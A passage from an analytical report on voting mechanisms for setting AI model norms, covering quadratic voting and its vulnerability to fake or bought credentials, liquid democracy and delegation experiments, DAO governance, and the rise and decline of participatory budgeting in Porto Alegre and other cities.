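People can still sell their credentials after a successful scan. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that these schemes give the promised protection only to the extent that people cannot resell or share their credentials and automated agents cannot produce them. For DAOs, *Concave is the New Linear* adds that the credentials an attacker needs must cost more than the attack would bring in. If credentials sold for $20 each, an attacker could buy 501 for about $10,000 and outvote 500 genuine participants. That would be a small expense for a retailer who stood to gain $1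 million from a change to a chatbot's rule on product recommendations.

Friends can get the same advantage without buying or faking anything. If someone with 100 credits gives 25 to each of three friends who will vote as asked, the four of them cast 20 votes instead of 10. All four would pass an identity check. In the California example, Weyl estimated that three to seven people colluding in secret might be enough to distort the result, but that about a thousand would be needed if the public expected collusion. An organiser could forbid credit transfers, which would at least force colluders to recruit people with their own credits.

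### Fees, deposits and second votes

If checking identity is too intrusive, a DAO can charge more for each account instead. Suppose the fee in the earlier example rises from one token to 100. The holder of 10,000 tokens can now get only 500 votes by splitting, down from 5,000, but that is still five times what they would get without splitting. Anyone with 100 tokens or fewer can no longer afford to vote. A fee high enough to hinder a rich attacker therefore shuts out the small holders whom quadratic voting was meant to help.

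Refundable deposits burden small holders less, but they also burden attackers less, since attackers get their money back. Some DAOs give more weight to tokens that people have held for longer. This deters someone who buys tokens shortly before a vote, as the group behind Proposal 289 did, but a patient attacker can fill the accounts well in advance.

Another option is to hold two votes under different rules. *Concave is the New Linear* describes a version in which a proposal must pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker who wins the quadratic vote cheaply still has to pay full price to win the token vote. The largest holders can't pass proposals alone, but they can still block everyone else's. The arrangement needs no identity checks, though it gives small holders less influence than quadratic voting is meant to give them.

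The other version, an *identity quorum*, requires votes in favour from a minimum number of verified people as well as enough token votes. A single large holder therefore cannot pass a proposal without finding real supporters or buying credentials. But because the quorum counts only supporters, a proposal can meet a minimum of 500 even if 5,000 verified people vote against it. A full second chamber, in which each verified person had one vote, would count those opponents too. Both arrangements have the exclusion and privacy problems of whatever identity check they use. And a system that can reliably tell people apart could give each of them one vote, so keeping the token vote needs a separate justification.

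### The Inclusive.AI experiment

Inclusive.AI, one of the ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023, has tried these voting rules on a question about AI behaviour (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning AI with Public Values*). The team recruited 114 US adults who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. Participants looked at GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, told a chatbot what they thought of it, and discussed it in groups. They then had 48 hours to divide their tokens among four options for how models should handle political video.

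The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. Voting was either quadratic or weighted (one vote per token). Tokens were either divided equally or split so that 20 percent of the people held 80 percent of them. In the unequal groups, each large holder had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others.

| Condition | People | Keep the current model | Give more specific facts | Add a user feedback loop | Analyse speakers' emotions | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
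|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, unequal | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

The percentages are averages of how each person divided their tokens. They don't add up to 100, perhaps because some people left tokens unused. The order of the options was the same in all four groups, with more specific facts first and the current model last.

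Sharma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the large holders influenced the outcome, because the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions was narrower in the unequal groups. Under weighted voting, the gap fell from about 10 percentage points to 5. These averages cannot support that conclusion, because they count every participant equally, regardless of how many tokens they had. Suppose that in a group of 30, the six large holders put all their tokens on the feedback loop and the other 24 people put all theirs on specific facts. The feedback loop would average 20 percent, but it would win a weighted vote with 80 percent. A change in the average shows only that people in different groups divided their tokens differently.

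Chance could easily explain that 5-point change, because individual answers varied so much that its margin of error is roughly 13 points. The sample is even smaller for the outcome of a vote, since each condition produced only one result and depended on about six large holders. Testing whether large holders change results would require running the vote in many groups, handing out the extra tokens at random each time, and comparing the weighted totals with the totals under one vote per person.

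The rule's effect is clearer from simple arithmetic than from the experiment. If everyone in the group of 30 puts all their tokens on one option, the six large holders have 80 percent of the votes under weighted voting. Under quadratic voting, each large holder has four times as many votes as a small holder instead of 16 times as many, so together the six have half. The effective number of deciders rises from about 9 to 19. Quadratic voting spreads influence in a group like this one, where the organiser has recruited each participant and handed out the tokens.

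The evidence on how participants felt is somewhat better. Those with equal tokens rated the process as more politically equal, and chance would not readily explain the difference. Satisfaction barely differed between groups, and it was highest in the group with quadratic votes and unequal tokens, so people can be content with a process that gives a few of them much more power. The paper also states that quadratic voting gave marginalised participants more influence than one person, one vote, but the experiment did not include a one-person-one-vote ballot for comparison. Some participants doubted that any developer would act on the result.

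### Do tokens belong in decisions about AI norms?

Hardly anyone has tried to govern an AI model this way outside experiments. Allen and colleagues found that researchers and companies had explored community control over the values of AI models but had not put it into practice. They cite the difficulty of combining very different values and companies' lack of a strong reason to give up control. Some blockchain projects use token votes for AI infrastructure. Bittensor, a distributed network for training AI, lets token holders vote on how to run parts of the network and share out rewards. The survey found that governance in two others, Modulus Labs and Giza, covered only technical settings, not the models themselves.

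Supporters of DAOs hope that a blockchain could make a public decision binding, but a vote on model norms cannot retrain a model the way a Compound vote changes software. Allen and colleagues describe a possible substitute, in which a developer deposits money and forfeits the money unless it can prove that it trained the model as the voters decided. These proofs are far from practical for the most advanced models. They would also show only that the developer followed the agreed training procedure, and a model trained on a rule may still break it.

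A blockchain could make it easier to keep a permanent public record of which principles people chose and how those principles changed. This would help outsiders check whether a developer had quietly dropped a principle, but a developer could already publish such a record without token votes.

The best argument for token voting is that people who own part of a system suffer if they run it badly. This argument has some force for a lending service, whose token holders lose money when the treasury does. It is much weaker for a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would own no tokens but would still have to live with the rules. A political party or an advertiser could buy tokens to gain influence over those people without sharing any of the harm. Quadratic voting doesn't remove this objection even when it works perfectly, because a richer person still gets more votes.

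Tradable tokens might suit a community that pays to adapt an open model for its own members, as long as people who dislike the result can easily use another. The original version of quadratic voting is more promising for norms that apply to the general public. A developer could give every member of a recruited panel 100 credits that they can't sell or transfer. A member could use all 100 to cast 10 votes for one rule they care deeply about, or 5 votes for each of four rules. Anthropic's 2023 exercise gave every principle the same weight, and credits would have shown which ones mattered most to people. The extra arithmetic would make the task more tiring, so it would be sensible to test first whether the votes reveal anything that simply asking people how important each rule is would not.

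## Does delegation cure low turnout or concentrate power?

Delegation should save participants work, unlike quadratic voting, which adds to it. People who have no time for a question can give their vote to someone who does. So far, delegation has appealed mostly to people who were already active, and their votes tend to go to a few well-known delegates.

### How liquid democracy works

*Liquid democracy* lets each person vote on a question directly or delegate their vote to anyone else, usually with the right to take it back at any time. Lewis Carroll proposed something similar in 1884. Delegations can form chains. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts three votes. If Carla then delegates to Ana, nobody casts any of them unless a rule breaks the loop.

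LiquidFeedback, a platform that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, suspends a person's delegation whenever they vote themselves (*Power in Liquid Democracy*, 2026). Ana can therefore overrule Carla on one question without looking for a new delegate. Compound's token holders have less control because of the snapshot before each vote. A holder who dislikes how a delegate votes can't take back the tokens' votes until the next proposal.

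*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes the aim as approximating direct democracy while allowing for people's limited time and attention. In the calculus of voting, delegation lowers the cost *C*, because someone can choose a delegate once instead of studying every question. Unlike a voter in a parliamentary election, they can also choose different delegates for different subjects, such as a nurse for votes on medical advice and a journalist for votes on political content. Delegation appeals to people worn out by consultations because they can stop taking part without losing their say.

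### Why a crowd can beat an expert

*When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how delegation can go wrong. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each ordinary voter has a two in three chance of finding it, while one expert has a four in five chance. If everyone delegates to the expert, the group is right 80 percent of the time, however large it is. If everyone votes instead, individual mistakes tend to cancel out, and the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

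| Ordinary voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74% |
| 7 | 83% |
| 25 | 96% |
| 101 | over 99.9% |

Partial delegation can also make a group's decisions worse. If 100 ordinary voters and the expert all vote, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. If 20 of the ordinary voters delegate to the expert, the expert has 21 votes, and the majority is wrong about once in 20 decisions. If 50 delegate, the expert alone holds a majority of the votes.

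Even the first delegation doesn't make the result more likely to be right here. It changes the result only when the ordinary voters who disagree with the expert outnumber those who agree by exactly two. A majority with a two-vote lead is right four times in five, the same as the expert. Each further delegation lets the expert overrule a larger lead, which is more likely to be right than the expert is.

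This arithmetic depends on people making their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same misleading article, a hundred of them may be little wiser than one, and the expert may be the better guide.

### When delegation helps

Delegation can improve decisions when the people who hand over their votes would otherwise be close to guessing. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some non-experts may be barely more accurate than a coin toss, a group can always do better with a little delegation than with everyone voting. The theorem assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and knows who the experts are.

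Delegated votes also have to be spread among delegates. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that if people choose delegates only from their own contacts, no general rule for delegating is guaranteed to outperform direct voting. This holds even if everyone picks someone better informed than themselves, because too many may pick the same person.

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) responds that this result depends on extreme cases. It shows that delegation does no serious harm in a large group if delegation raises the average accuracy of the votes by some fixed amount and the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

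In one of their models, people can delegate to anyone and slightly prefer those who are better informed. The number of votes held by the largest delegate grows no faster than the logarithm of the group's size, so going from 1,000 people to a million would only double that limit. Chatterjee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for networks in which nobody has vastly more contacts than anyone else. Their result doesn't cover social media, where a few accounts have millions of followers.

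### Do people delegate sparingly?

The economists Mooers, Alessandra Casella and colleagues tested their theorem in two experiments. In the first, 300 participants, mostly students, guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and learned how reliable it was. Experts' hints were right 70 percent of the time, and other people's between 50 and 70 percent. Groups of five had one expert, and groups of fifteen had three.

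In theory, accuracy would have been highest if about 22 percent of non-experts had delegated in the small groups and 16 percent in the large ones. The actual rates were two to three and a half times as high. In three of four comparisons, groups that could delegate were right less often than they would have been if everyone had voted, though these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Even ideal delegation would have helped little, raising accuracy in the groups of five from 71.7 to 73.1 percent.

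The researchers therefore used the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and compared the two rules only on decisions where they gave different answers. Universal voting was right more often in 70 percent of the simulations with groups of five and 67 percent of those with groups of fifteen. Letting people abstain worked slightly better than making everyone vote.

In the second experiment, 550 people recruited online judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, without knowing exactly how accurate they or the experts were. Half could delegate and half could abstain. Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and universal voting beat delegation on the disputed decisions in at least 87 percent of simulations for groups of 5, 15 and 125. Participants thought the experts were right about 70 percent of the time, but the experts' actual accuracy was 63 percent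 on the easier version of the task and 59 percent on the harder one.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget that others are delegating too. Someone whose hint is 65 percent accurate sees that the expert's is 70 percent accurate and delegates, which would be sensible if nobody else were involved. In the groups of five, people with hints at least that good delegated 37 percent of the time but abstained only 9 percent of the time.

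Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2025), a later version of the work by Halpern and colleagues. In six experiments, 168 people in groups with existing social ties could answer a set of quiz questions or name someone in their group to answer for them. They delegated 47 percent of the time. People who knew less delegated more often, and people who knew more received more delegations. In one experiment, however, a single person received over half of the votes.

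Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation made groups more likely to be right, but Mooers and colleagues point out that the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Participants in Berinsky and colleagues' quiz could delegate to anyone in their group, while Mooers and colleagues allowed delegation only to the fifth of the group labelled as experts. The wider choice may explain why high rates of delegation did less harm in the quiz.

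### Is a delegate better than silence?

Neither set of experiments tested participation fatigue. Everyone turned up and voting took little effort, so full participation was a realistic alternative to delegation. In an open consultation, people who might delegate would usually give no input otherwise.

Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated that situation with survey data from 222 residents of Aarau, a Swiss town that let people divide points among local projects. In the simulation, the half of respondents with the least expertise either stayed away or delegated to residents with the most. Li and Pournaras scored how closely the funded projects matched what all 222 would have chosen, with 1 as a perfect match.

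The score was 0.847 when the less expert half stayed away and slightly lower, 0.825, when they delegated. The delegates were older and gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a boule project, neither of which got funding in at least 90 percent of the simulations. When each delegate instead cast the average ballot of the people they represented, the score rose to 0.908 and both projects got funding every time.

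Delegates with more expertise thus replaced other people's preferences with their own. The average ballot avoids this, but the organiser has to know what the absent people want, which would probably take a survey. If they are willing to answer one, the organiser could count their answers directly.

### What token holders did with the option

DAOs have tried delegation on a much larger scale. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall summarises a study with Sho Miyazaki of 18 DAOs between 2021 and 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. The article appeared on the website of a16z, an investment firm that Hall advises and that is one of the most popular delegates in Compound.

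Holders had delegated only about 17 percent of voting power to others. Delegates voted on an average of 33 percent of proposals, so evidently they lose interest too, or never had much. If every delegate had voted at that rate, delegates would have cast only about 6 percent of total voting power on holders' behalf in a typical vote. The true figure is probably higher, because more active delegates received more tokens.

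Medium-small holders delegated most often, which makes sense if studying proposals isn't worth their time. But holders who had voted more in the past were also more likely to delegate, and Hall concludes that delegation mainly gave active voters another option instead of drawing in inactive ones. Participation rose substantially when DAOs built online hubs where holders could find a delegate, but those DAOs may also have promoted votes in other ways.

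Hall is less worried about concentration, because even the most powerful delegates usually hold a small fraction of all tokens in circulation. They dominate votes largely because most tokens go unused. But only cast votes decide the result, and Pahari and colleagues found that delegation often concentrated those votes further. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation*, by June 2025 a single delegate controlled half of the delegated votes in ENS. In 2022, Fritsch and colleagues had found that it took 18 delegates to form a majority there, though some of the difference may come from how the two studies counted.

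Token holders seem to reward delegates who serve them well. Fan, Shu and Xie (2025), in *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?*, studied two years of votes at MakerDAO, which issues crypto loans. They counted a delegate's vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the token's price or opposed one that lowered it. Delegates who voted correctly more often gained more tokens over the following month. A one-standard-deviation improvement in voting record was associated with an extra 1.5 percentage points of token growth, compared with average growth of about 2 points.

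Delegates who owned tokens that competed with MakerDAO's were more likely to vote incorrectly. Fan and colleagues suspect their figures understate the problem, because delegates can hide such tokens in other accounts. MakerDAO's token holders could at least judge their delegates by the token's price, but chatbot users would have no such measure.

Delegates may also attract votes by being easy to find. The voting platform Tally listed the delegates with the most voting power first by default. *Fairness in Token Delegation* argues that this helps the largest delegates grow, and that many holders end up with delegates who don't share their priorities. The researchers linked forum posts to 391 accounts and used a language model to identify what each person cared about. But they report no figure for how often holders and their delegates disagreed, and did not test whether the order of the list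 affected anyone's choice. A DAO could test this by showing half its visitors the list in random order.

### The professor whose vote was "like a decree"

Delegation can concentrate votes even without unequal wealth. Members of the German Pirate Party had one vote each, but a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg received so many delegations that Der Spiegel, quoted by Berinsky and colleagues, wrote that his "vote was like a decree". Li and Pournaras cite research showing that delegations in LiquidFeedback became more concentrated over time as a few "super voters" emerged.

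LiquidFeedback let members see who already held delegations, which may have encouraged them to choose delegates who were already popular. Li and Pournaras simulated 150 voters who arrived one at a time and could pass on votes delegated to them. When voters could see which delegates were popular, one person ended up with almost all the votes. When delegations stayed secret until the count, the effective number of delegates was about 10 and the largest had about 24 percent of the votes. The result depends on how strongly people copy one another, which no experiment on liquid democracy has measured.

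Any member could have voted directly or withdrawn their delegation, so even if the professor's vote was like a decree, that wasn't necessarily capture. But the number of delegations doesn't show how many members approved of the professor's votes and how many had forgotten they had delegated.

### Can limits on delegation help?

An expiry date stops forgotten delegations from continuing indefinitely. MakerDAO's delegation contracts last one year, after which a delegate has to attract holders again. This gives newcomers a chance but brings back some of the work that delegation was meant to save. The people most likely to miss a renewal are the inactive holders whom delegates were meant to represent. A yearly message with the delegate's voting record and a renewal button would help, although some people would renew without reading it.

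A cap on the share of votes one person can cast limits concentration directly. If nobody can cast more than 1 percent of the votes in a decision, at least 100 people have to cast votes, and the effective number of deciders can't fall below 100. Halpern and colleagues note that a cap requires a central authority to monitor delegations. Popular delegates could also evade the cap by directing surplus supporters to an ally who votes the same way.

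A delegation system has to reassign surplus votes and the votes of people whose delegate doesn't turn up. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) proposes that people list several delegates in order of preference, so that fewer votes are lost when a delegate abstains or a chain of delegations forms a loop. Li and Pournaras add a fallback ballot, which counts only if every delegate on the list fails. They tested this on data from 20 participatory budgeting votes by removing the 30 percent of delegates with the most support. Ranked lists and fallback ballots reduced the share of uncounted ballots to 3 percent, from 26 percent when each person had one delegate. But the 3 percent figure assumes that everyone who delegates also fills in a ballot, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

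Some systems let people split a vote among several delegates. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) shows that splitting lets an organiser identify the arrangement most likely to produce the right answer if they know how accurate each person is, which in practice they wouldn't. Splitting also does little to spread power if everyone divides their vote among the same few celebrities. Delegation did spread power in 0x, which allows splitting, but a single case is weak evidence.

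Matching people with delegates who share their views could help those who pick a famous delegate without knowing what that person believes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* points to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website that compares a voter's answers to policy questions with the parties' positions. Halpern and colleagues cite a theoretical result that when people choose the representative with the closest platform, the outcome is nearer the middle of public opinion than under ordinary representative democracy. Delegates might adjust their answers to attract votes, so a matching tool should also use their voting records. Whoever writes the questions decides which disagreements affect the match, so a developer that ran the tool would have another form of agenda control.

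For a tired public, the most promising limits on delegation are those that require nothing from participants, such as capping delegations, listing delegates in random order and hiding their totals until voting ends. An organiser that hides the totals can still publish how each delegate voted, which people need to know to hold delegates to account.

### Delegates in a process on AI norms

Most of the theory assumes that a question has a right answer, but many questions about model norms don't. A psychiatrist may know better than most people how someone in crisis will probably react to a chatbot's reply, but has no special authority on how much privacy that person should give up for safety. People could listen to the psychiatrist on the first point and still cast their own votes on the second. Mooers and colleagues note that people who don't share an expert's aims are better off under a system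 with abstention, where those who disagree with the expert keep some influence.

Delegation would also defeat the purpose of a recruited panel. If 400 of 1,000 members delegated their votes to the same campaign group, the effective number of deciders would fall to about 6, and balancing the sample would have achieved little. If the questionnaire is too long, shortening it or giving each member only some of the questions would be better than delegation.

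Delegates are more useful in a standing open process. A disability organisation or a teachers' union could read each draft, compare it with the last one and object if a promised change was missing, which few individual users would do. The developer could tell people how their delegate intended to vote and let them overrule that vote before the deadline, as LiquidFeedback did.

Such delegates would be targets for lobbying. A retailer that wanted a weaker rule on product recommendations would find it easier to win over one delegate with 100,000 votes than 100,000 users. Li and Pournaras report that people can already buy delegated votes in Arbitrum, one proposal at a time. MakerDAO required its paid delegates to disclose their identities and conflicts of interest. A developer could require its delegates to disclose these and their sources of funding.

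Some delegates would need to be paid, or the work would fall to organisations that could already afford it. MakerDAO favoured smaller delegates by paying them more per token. Pay rose with the square root of the number of tokens a delegate represented, up to $12,000 a month at 10,000 tokens, so a delegate with 2,500 tokens earned $6,000 before adjustments. MakerDAO then adjusted pay according to how often delegates voted and explained their votes. An AI developer could copy this formula, but delegates who depended on the developer's money might hesitate to criticise it, so an independent fund would be a safer source.

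Delegation reduces the effort of taking part, but it probably won't bring back people who left because nobody used their earlier answers. A delegate with a large following may be harder to ignore than a single commenter, but the developer could still reject the delegate's requests.

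## What has happened to turnout and control in participatory budgeting?

A successful round of participatory budgeting produces something residents can see, such as a road or playground. In Porto Alegre, attendance grew for more than a decade while the city built most of what residents chose. The city later stopped delivering many of the projects, and a small group of regular participants gained control of the council that ran the process.

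### The yearly cycle

Each round usually has four stages. People can tire of the process, or a group can gain control of it, at any of them.

| Stage | Why people may tire | How a group may gain control |
|---|---|---|
| Residents propose projects | Proposals take time to write, and most fail | Organised groups submit more of them |
| Officials screen the proposals | Unexplained rejections discourage people | Officials remove ideas they dislike |
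| Residents vote | Meetings are frequent or ballots are long | A bloc votes together, or one person votes many times |
| The city builds the winners | Delays make the next round seem pointless | Officials build their allies' projects first |

Porto Alegre originally used meetings instead of a ballot, as Abers, Brandão and colleagues (2018) describe in *Porto Alegre*. Residents drew up proposals at neighbourhood meetings. Larger assemblies in each of 16 regions then elected delegates, who spent several months ranking the proposals. Each region also sent two members to a citywide budget council, which divided the money among regions and published an Investment Plan listing every project and its cost.

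The number of delegates depended on attendance, so associations that could bring many people gained influence. To offset this, the council used a formula that gave more money to regions with poor infrastructure.

Screening has since become more restrictive. By 2023, officials were offering residents a menu of ready-made works and telling them that these would be easier to get than their own ideas.

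### How Porto Alegre's programme grew

The programme almost failed in its first year. About 720 people took part in 1989, but staff pay took up 98 percent of the city's revenue, so the city could not build what they asked for. Melgar (2015), in *The Perilous Paths of Deeper Democracy*, reports that interest fell and then returned once the city began to deliver. New local taxes and larger federal transfers had made this possible. Investment rose from 3.2 percent of city spending in 1989 to 17 percent in 1992.

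Annual attendance in Porto Alegre had reached 17,397 by 2002, according to Müller and Fedozzi's *Democratização e desdemocratização na metrópole de Porto Alegre* (2024). Until 2000, the city completed about 96 percent of the chosen projects.

Even at that peak, only about 1.3 percent of residents attended in a given year, but they were not always the same people. In a 2007 World Bank survey, 20 percent of the city's voters said they had been to at least one meeting, which would be about 200,000 people. Some respondents may have exaggerated, but annual turnout understates how many people the programme reached.

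Participants were poorer than the city's population as a whole. In 1998, 30.3 percent of them earned less than twice the minimum wage, compared with 11.4 percent of the population. The very poorest took part less, probably because they lacked time and information, and people under 25 were also underrepresented. Self-selection usually favours people with money and education, but this programme offered paving and sewers, which wealthier districts already had, so poorer residents had more to gain from taking part.

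### Why did it decline?

The delays began while the Workers' Party, which had created the programme, was still in power. The share of projects left unbuilt rose from 5 percent in 1999 to 33 percent in 2003, as the city ran short of money. The party lost the 2004 election to a coalition that had promised to keep the programme. Müller and Fedozzi put the completion rate at 75 percent for 2001–04 and 36 percent for 2005–08. Melgar gives 47.5 percent for 2005–10, using figures from a local organisation that monitored the programme.

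A shortage of money explains how the decline began, but not what happened later. The city's finances had recovered by 2008, yet in Müller and Fedozzi's figures the programme's share of the investment budget fell from 55 percent that year to about 7 percent in 2009. Its share of the whole city budget also fell, from 6.1 to 0.9 percent, so the change did not come merely from higher investment elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2017, the city budgeted R$494 million for residents' choices and spent less than 1 percent of it.

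The change of party is a better explanation for this later period. Melgar points out in *A Time of Closure?* that Brazilian mayors draft the budget, can veto amendments and do not have to spend what the legislature adds. The Workers' Party had used these powers to build the programme. The Investment Plan had never been legally binding, and the party's successors used the same powers to withhold money while continuing to praise the programme.

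It is less clear how much the undelivered projects reduced attendance. Attendance fell after 2002 and did not return to that year's level until 2014, after a partial recovery in investment. But Abers and colleagues describe attendance after 2005 as relatively stable, even though the city had completed only 42 percent of the projects chosen between 2005 and 2016. Perhaps residents of poor neighbourhoods kept coming because they had few other ways to request public works such as roads.

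Those who came were increasingly dissatisfied. The share who said the city's explanations and accounts of the programme were satisfactory always or most of the time fell from 81 percent in 1995 to 39 percent in 2015. The surveys covered people at the assemblies, so they probably missed many of those who had already stopped coming.

There is less evidence that activists simply grew tired, although the work was demanding. It involved monthly evening meetings of an hour or two, bus fares, and many more meetings for delegates. Activists in Partenon, a district with strong residents' associations, gave other reasons for the decline. Some people thought the meetings had become a waste of time because nothing was built. Others had already got the water supply or sewer they wanted, so success can also reduce turnout. Meanwhile, some of the programme's organisers had taken jobs in government.

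In 2002, the city and the budget council cut the two annual rounds of assemblies to one, which reduced the burden on participants but also made officials less accountable. The first round had been residents' main chance to question officials about the previous year's projects, and residents now had to do this under a single agenda that also covered everything else.

### The councillors who removed their own term limits

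Control of the budget council narrowed even where attendance did not fall. Councillors originally had to leave after two one-year terms, but in 2008 they approved unlimited re-election with the city's support. New candidates also needed two years' service as delegates and 60 percent attendance at meetings. These requirements rewarded commitment but kept out newcomers and people with little free time.

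In the 1990s, an average of 78 percent of council members were new at each election, but from 2010 only about 30 percent were. In a 2009 survey, 52 percent of participants opposed unlimited re-election and 35 percent supported it.

Müller and Fedozzi suggest that community leaders may have wanted experienced representatives who could compete for scarce funds. Even so, this fits the definition of capture, because a small group had changed the rules to keep its position against the wishes of most participants. The formula favouring poorer regions also fell out of use as delayed projects piled up, so councillors and officials could negotiate privately over which ones to build. One scholar whom Abers and colleagues interviewed blamed "community oligarchies" allied with politicians.

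Politicians used the programme too. Prosecutors brought a case over falsified minutes and works that residents had not prioritised. A former secretary of public works lost his seat in the city legislature for using the programme's resources to win votes.

In March 2017, a new mayor suspended the assemblies, citing a lack of money and a backlog of 2,395 projects. Most budget councillors agreed to accept no new proposals that year and extended their own terms. The assemblies resumed in 2019 without choosing new projects, and stopped again during the pandemic.

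Porto Alegre's programme still exists, but on a much smaller scale. The city government reserved R$20 million for residents' requests in its 2025 budget proposal, twice as much as in 2022, the first year of the reserve. But in 2022 the city spent only about R$2 million on the programme, out of R$420 million in total investment.

### Why other Brazilian cities gave up

Porto Alegre's programme lasted longer than most. Bezerra and Junqueira (2022), in *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?*, count 267 Brazilian cities that tried participatory budgeting between 1989 and 2016. The number of active programmes peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell. Wampler and Avritzer, in *The Spread of Participatory Democracy in Brazil*, put the 2004 figure at 170, but other researchers agree that the number then fell. The political scientist Paolo Spada calculated in 2012 that programmes would disappear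 by 2024 if cities kept abandoning them at the same rate. They have not disappeared, but Wampler and Goldfrank (2022), in *The Rise, Spread, and Decline of Brazil's Participatory Budgeting*, describe them as close to disappearing.

Brian Wampler and Spada each found that cities with a Workers' Party mayor were more likely to adopt participatory budgeting. Spada suggested that the party had used it to build support and lost interest after winning the presidency in 2002. Bezerra and Junqueira objected that mayors from all parties abandoned programmes. Spada's model also showed only that the decline came after 2002, when much else was changing.

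They blame tighter budgets instead. Federal rules limited borrowing and required cities to spend fixed shares of their revenue on health and education, leaving less for the public works that residents usually chose. One study they cite found that local investment fell by 21.7 percent between 1998 and 2004. In their own data, cities were more likely to keep their programmes if they had larger budgets per person, invested more, or had the same party stay in power.

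These are correlations, and mayors who cared about participatory budgeting may also have given it more money. Leonardo Avritzer, another specialist, doubts that tight budgets were decisive. In a discussion that People Powered summarised in *Why did PB decline in Brazil and will Lula revive it?*, he argued that all large cities face financial constraints and that many had shifted investment towards big public works, which leave little room for participation.

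The same discussion covered Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, where residents grew frustrated after the media reported that fewer than 180 of more than 1,000 proposals had become projects. Those figures don't separate proposals that lost a vote from winning projects that the city never built. In 2013, the city turned the programme into something closer to a consultation.

Brazil has no national law requiring cities to hold participatory budgeting votes, so a mayor can end a programme even if residents still want to take part. Since 2018, Polish law has required larger cities to spend at least 0.5 percent of their budgets through such votes. This protects programmes from a change of mayor, though it doesn't ensure that officials deliver the winning projects on time.

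### Later programmes and online voting

New York, Paris and Madrid replaced most of the long participatory budgeting meetings with a vote that takes a few minutes. The cities' own counts show that turnout grew rapidly but remained low as a share of residents.

| City | Early vote | Later vote | Share of residents in later vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | about 6,000 (2012) | about 100,000 (2017) | about 2% in participating districts |
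| Paris | about 40,000 (2014) | over 200,000 (2018) | about 10% |
| Madrid | about 45,000 (2016) | about 91,000 (2018) | about 3% |

Much of New York's growth came from expanding the programme from 4 council districts to about 30. The average number of voters per district roughly doubled. Paris lets residents of any age or nationality vote, and many schoolchildren do. These totals do not show how many people voted again, so they cannot rule out fatigue among earlier voters.

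*Public Spending, By the People* (Public Agenda, 2016) examined who voted in New York and other North American programmes. In nearly all of them, Black residents and people on low incomes made up at least as large a share of voters as of the population. Hispanic residents were underrepresented in most places, while women and graduates were often overrepresented.

Online voting can attract new voters without reaching everyone equally. The best evidence comes from Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state around Porto Alegre, which held its own, much larger budget vote. *Effects of the Internet on Participation* (Spada, Mellon and colleagues, 2016) estimated that online voting raised total turnout there by 8.2 percent. Most people who voted online would not have voted otherwise. They were more likely than other voters to be young, male, well paid and well educated.

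These differences did not change the outcome. In *Does online voting change the outcome?*, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg (2017) compared 1.3 million online votes with 5.7 million offline votes in the state's 2014 ballot and found no difference in policy preferences. But the ballot covered public services that most people want. Opinions about how a chatbot should discuss sex or politics may differ more between young graduates and everyone else.

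An online option is not enough by itself to sustain turnout. Porto Alegre's first attempt at online participation attracted 593 people in 2001 and only 51 in 2003. Elected councillors resisted it, fearing that it would expose people who had put time into work in their communities to unfair competition.

### How much do local elites take?

Researchers in Indonesia tested how much influence local leaders have under different rules, which the history of one city can't show. They randomly assigned villages to different ways of making or monitoring decisions.

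In *Monitoring Corruption*, Benjamin Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were building roads with public money. He compared what each village said it had spent with engineers' estimates of what the road should have cost. Telling villages that government auditors would definitely check their accounts reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings where officials explained the spending had little effect on average. It helped only where elites had limited control and villagers had a personal reason to keep watch, such as protecting their own wages.

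In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), Olken had 49 villages choose projects either at meetings dominated by representatives or in a direct vote. Villagers were much more satisfied after a direct vote, but the projects chosen were largely the same. This suggests that the meetings' choices were already close to what most people wanted. It also means that satisfaction is a poor test of whether a process changes decisions. An AI developer could make users happier by holding a vote and still adopt the same rules it would have written without one.

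*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) tested directly for elite capture. In part of an experiment covering 640 villages, residents met to rank households from richest to poorest, and the poorest received a small payment. The researchers randomly chose whether to invite the whole community or only its leaders. They found no sign that leaders who met alone favoured their relatives.

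The meetings did show signs of fatigue. The researchers randomised the order in which each meeting discussed households, and villagers ranked the households discussed first more accurately than those discussed last.

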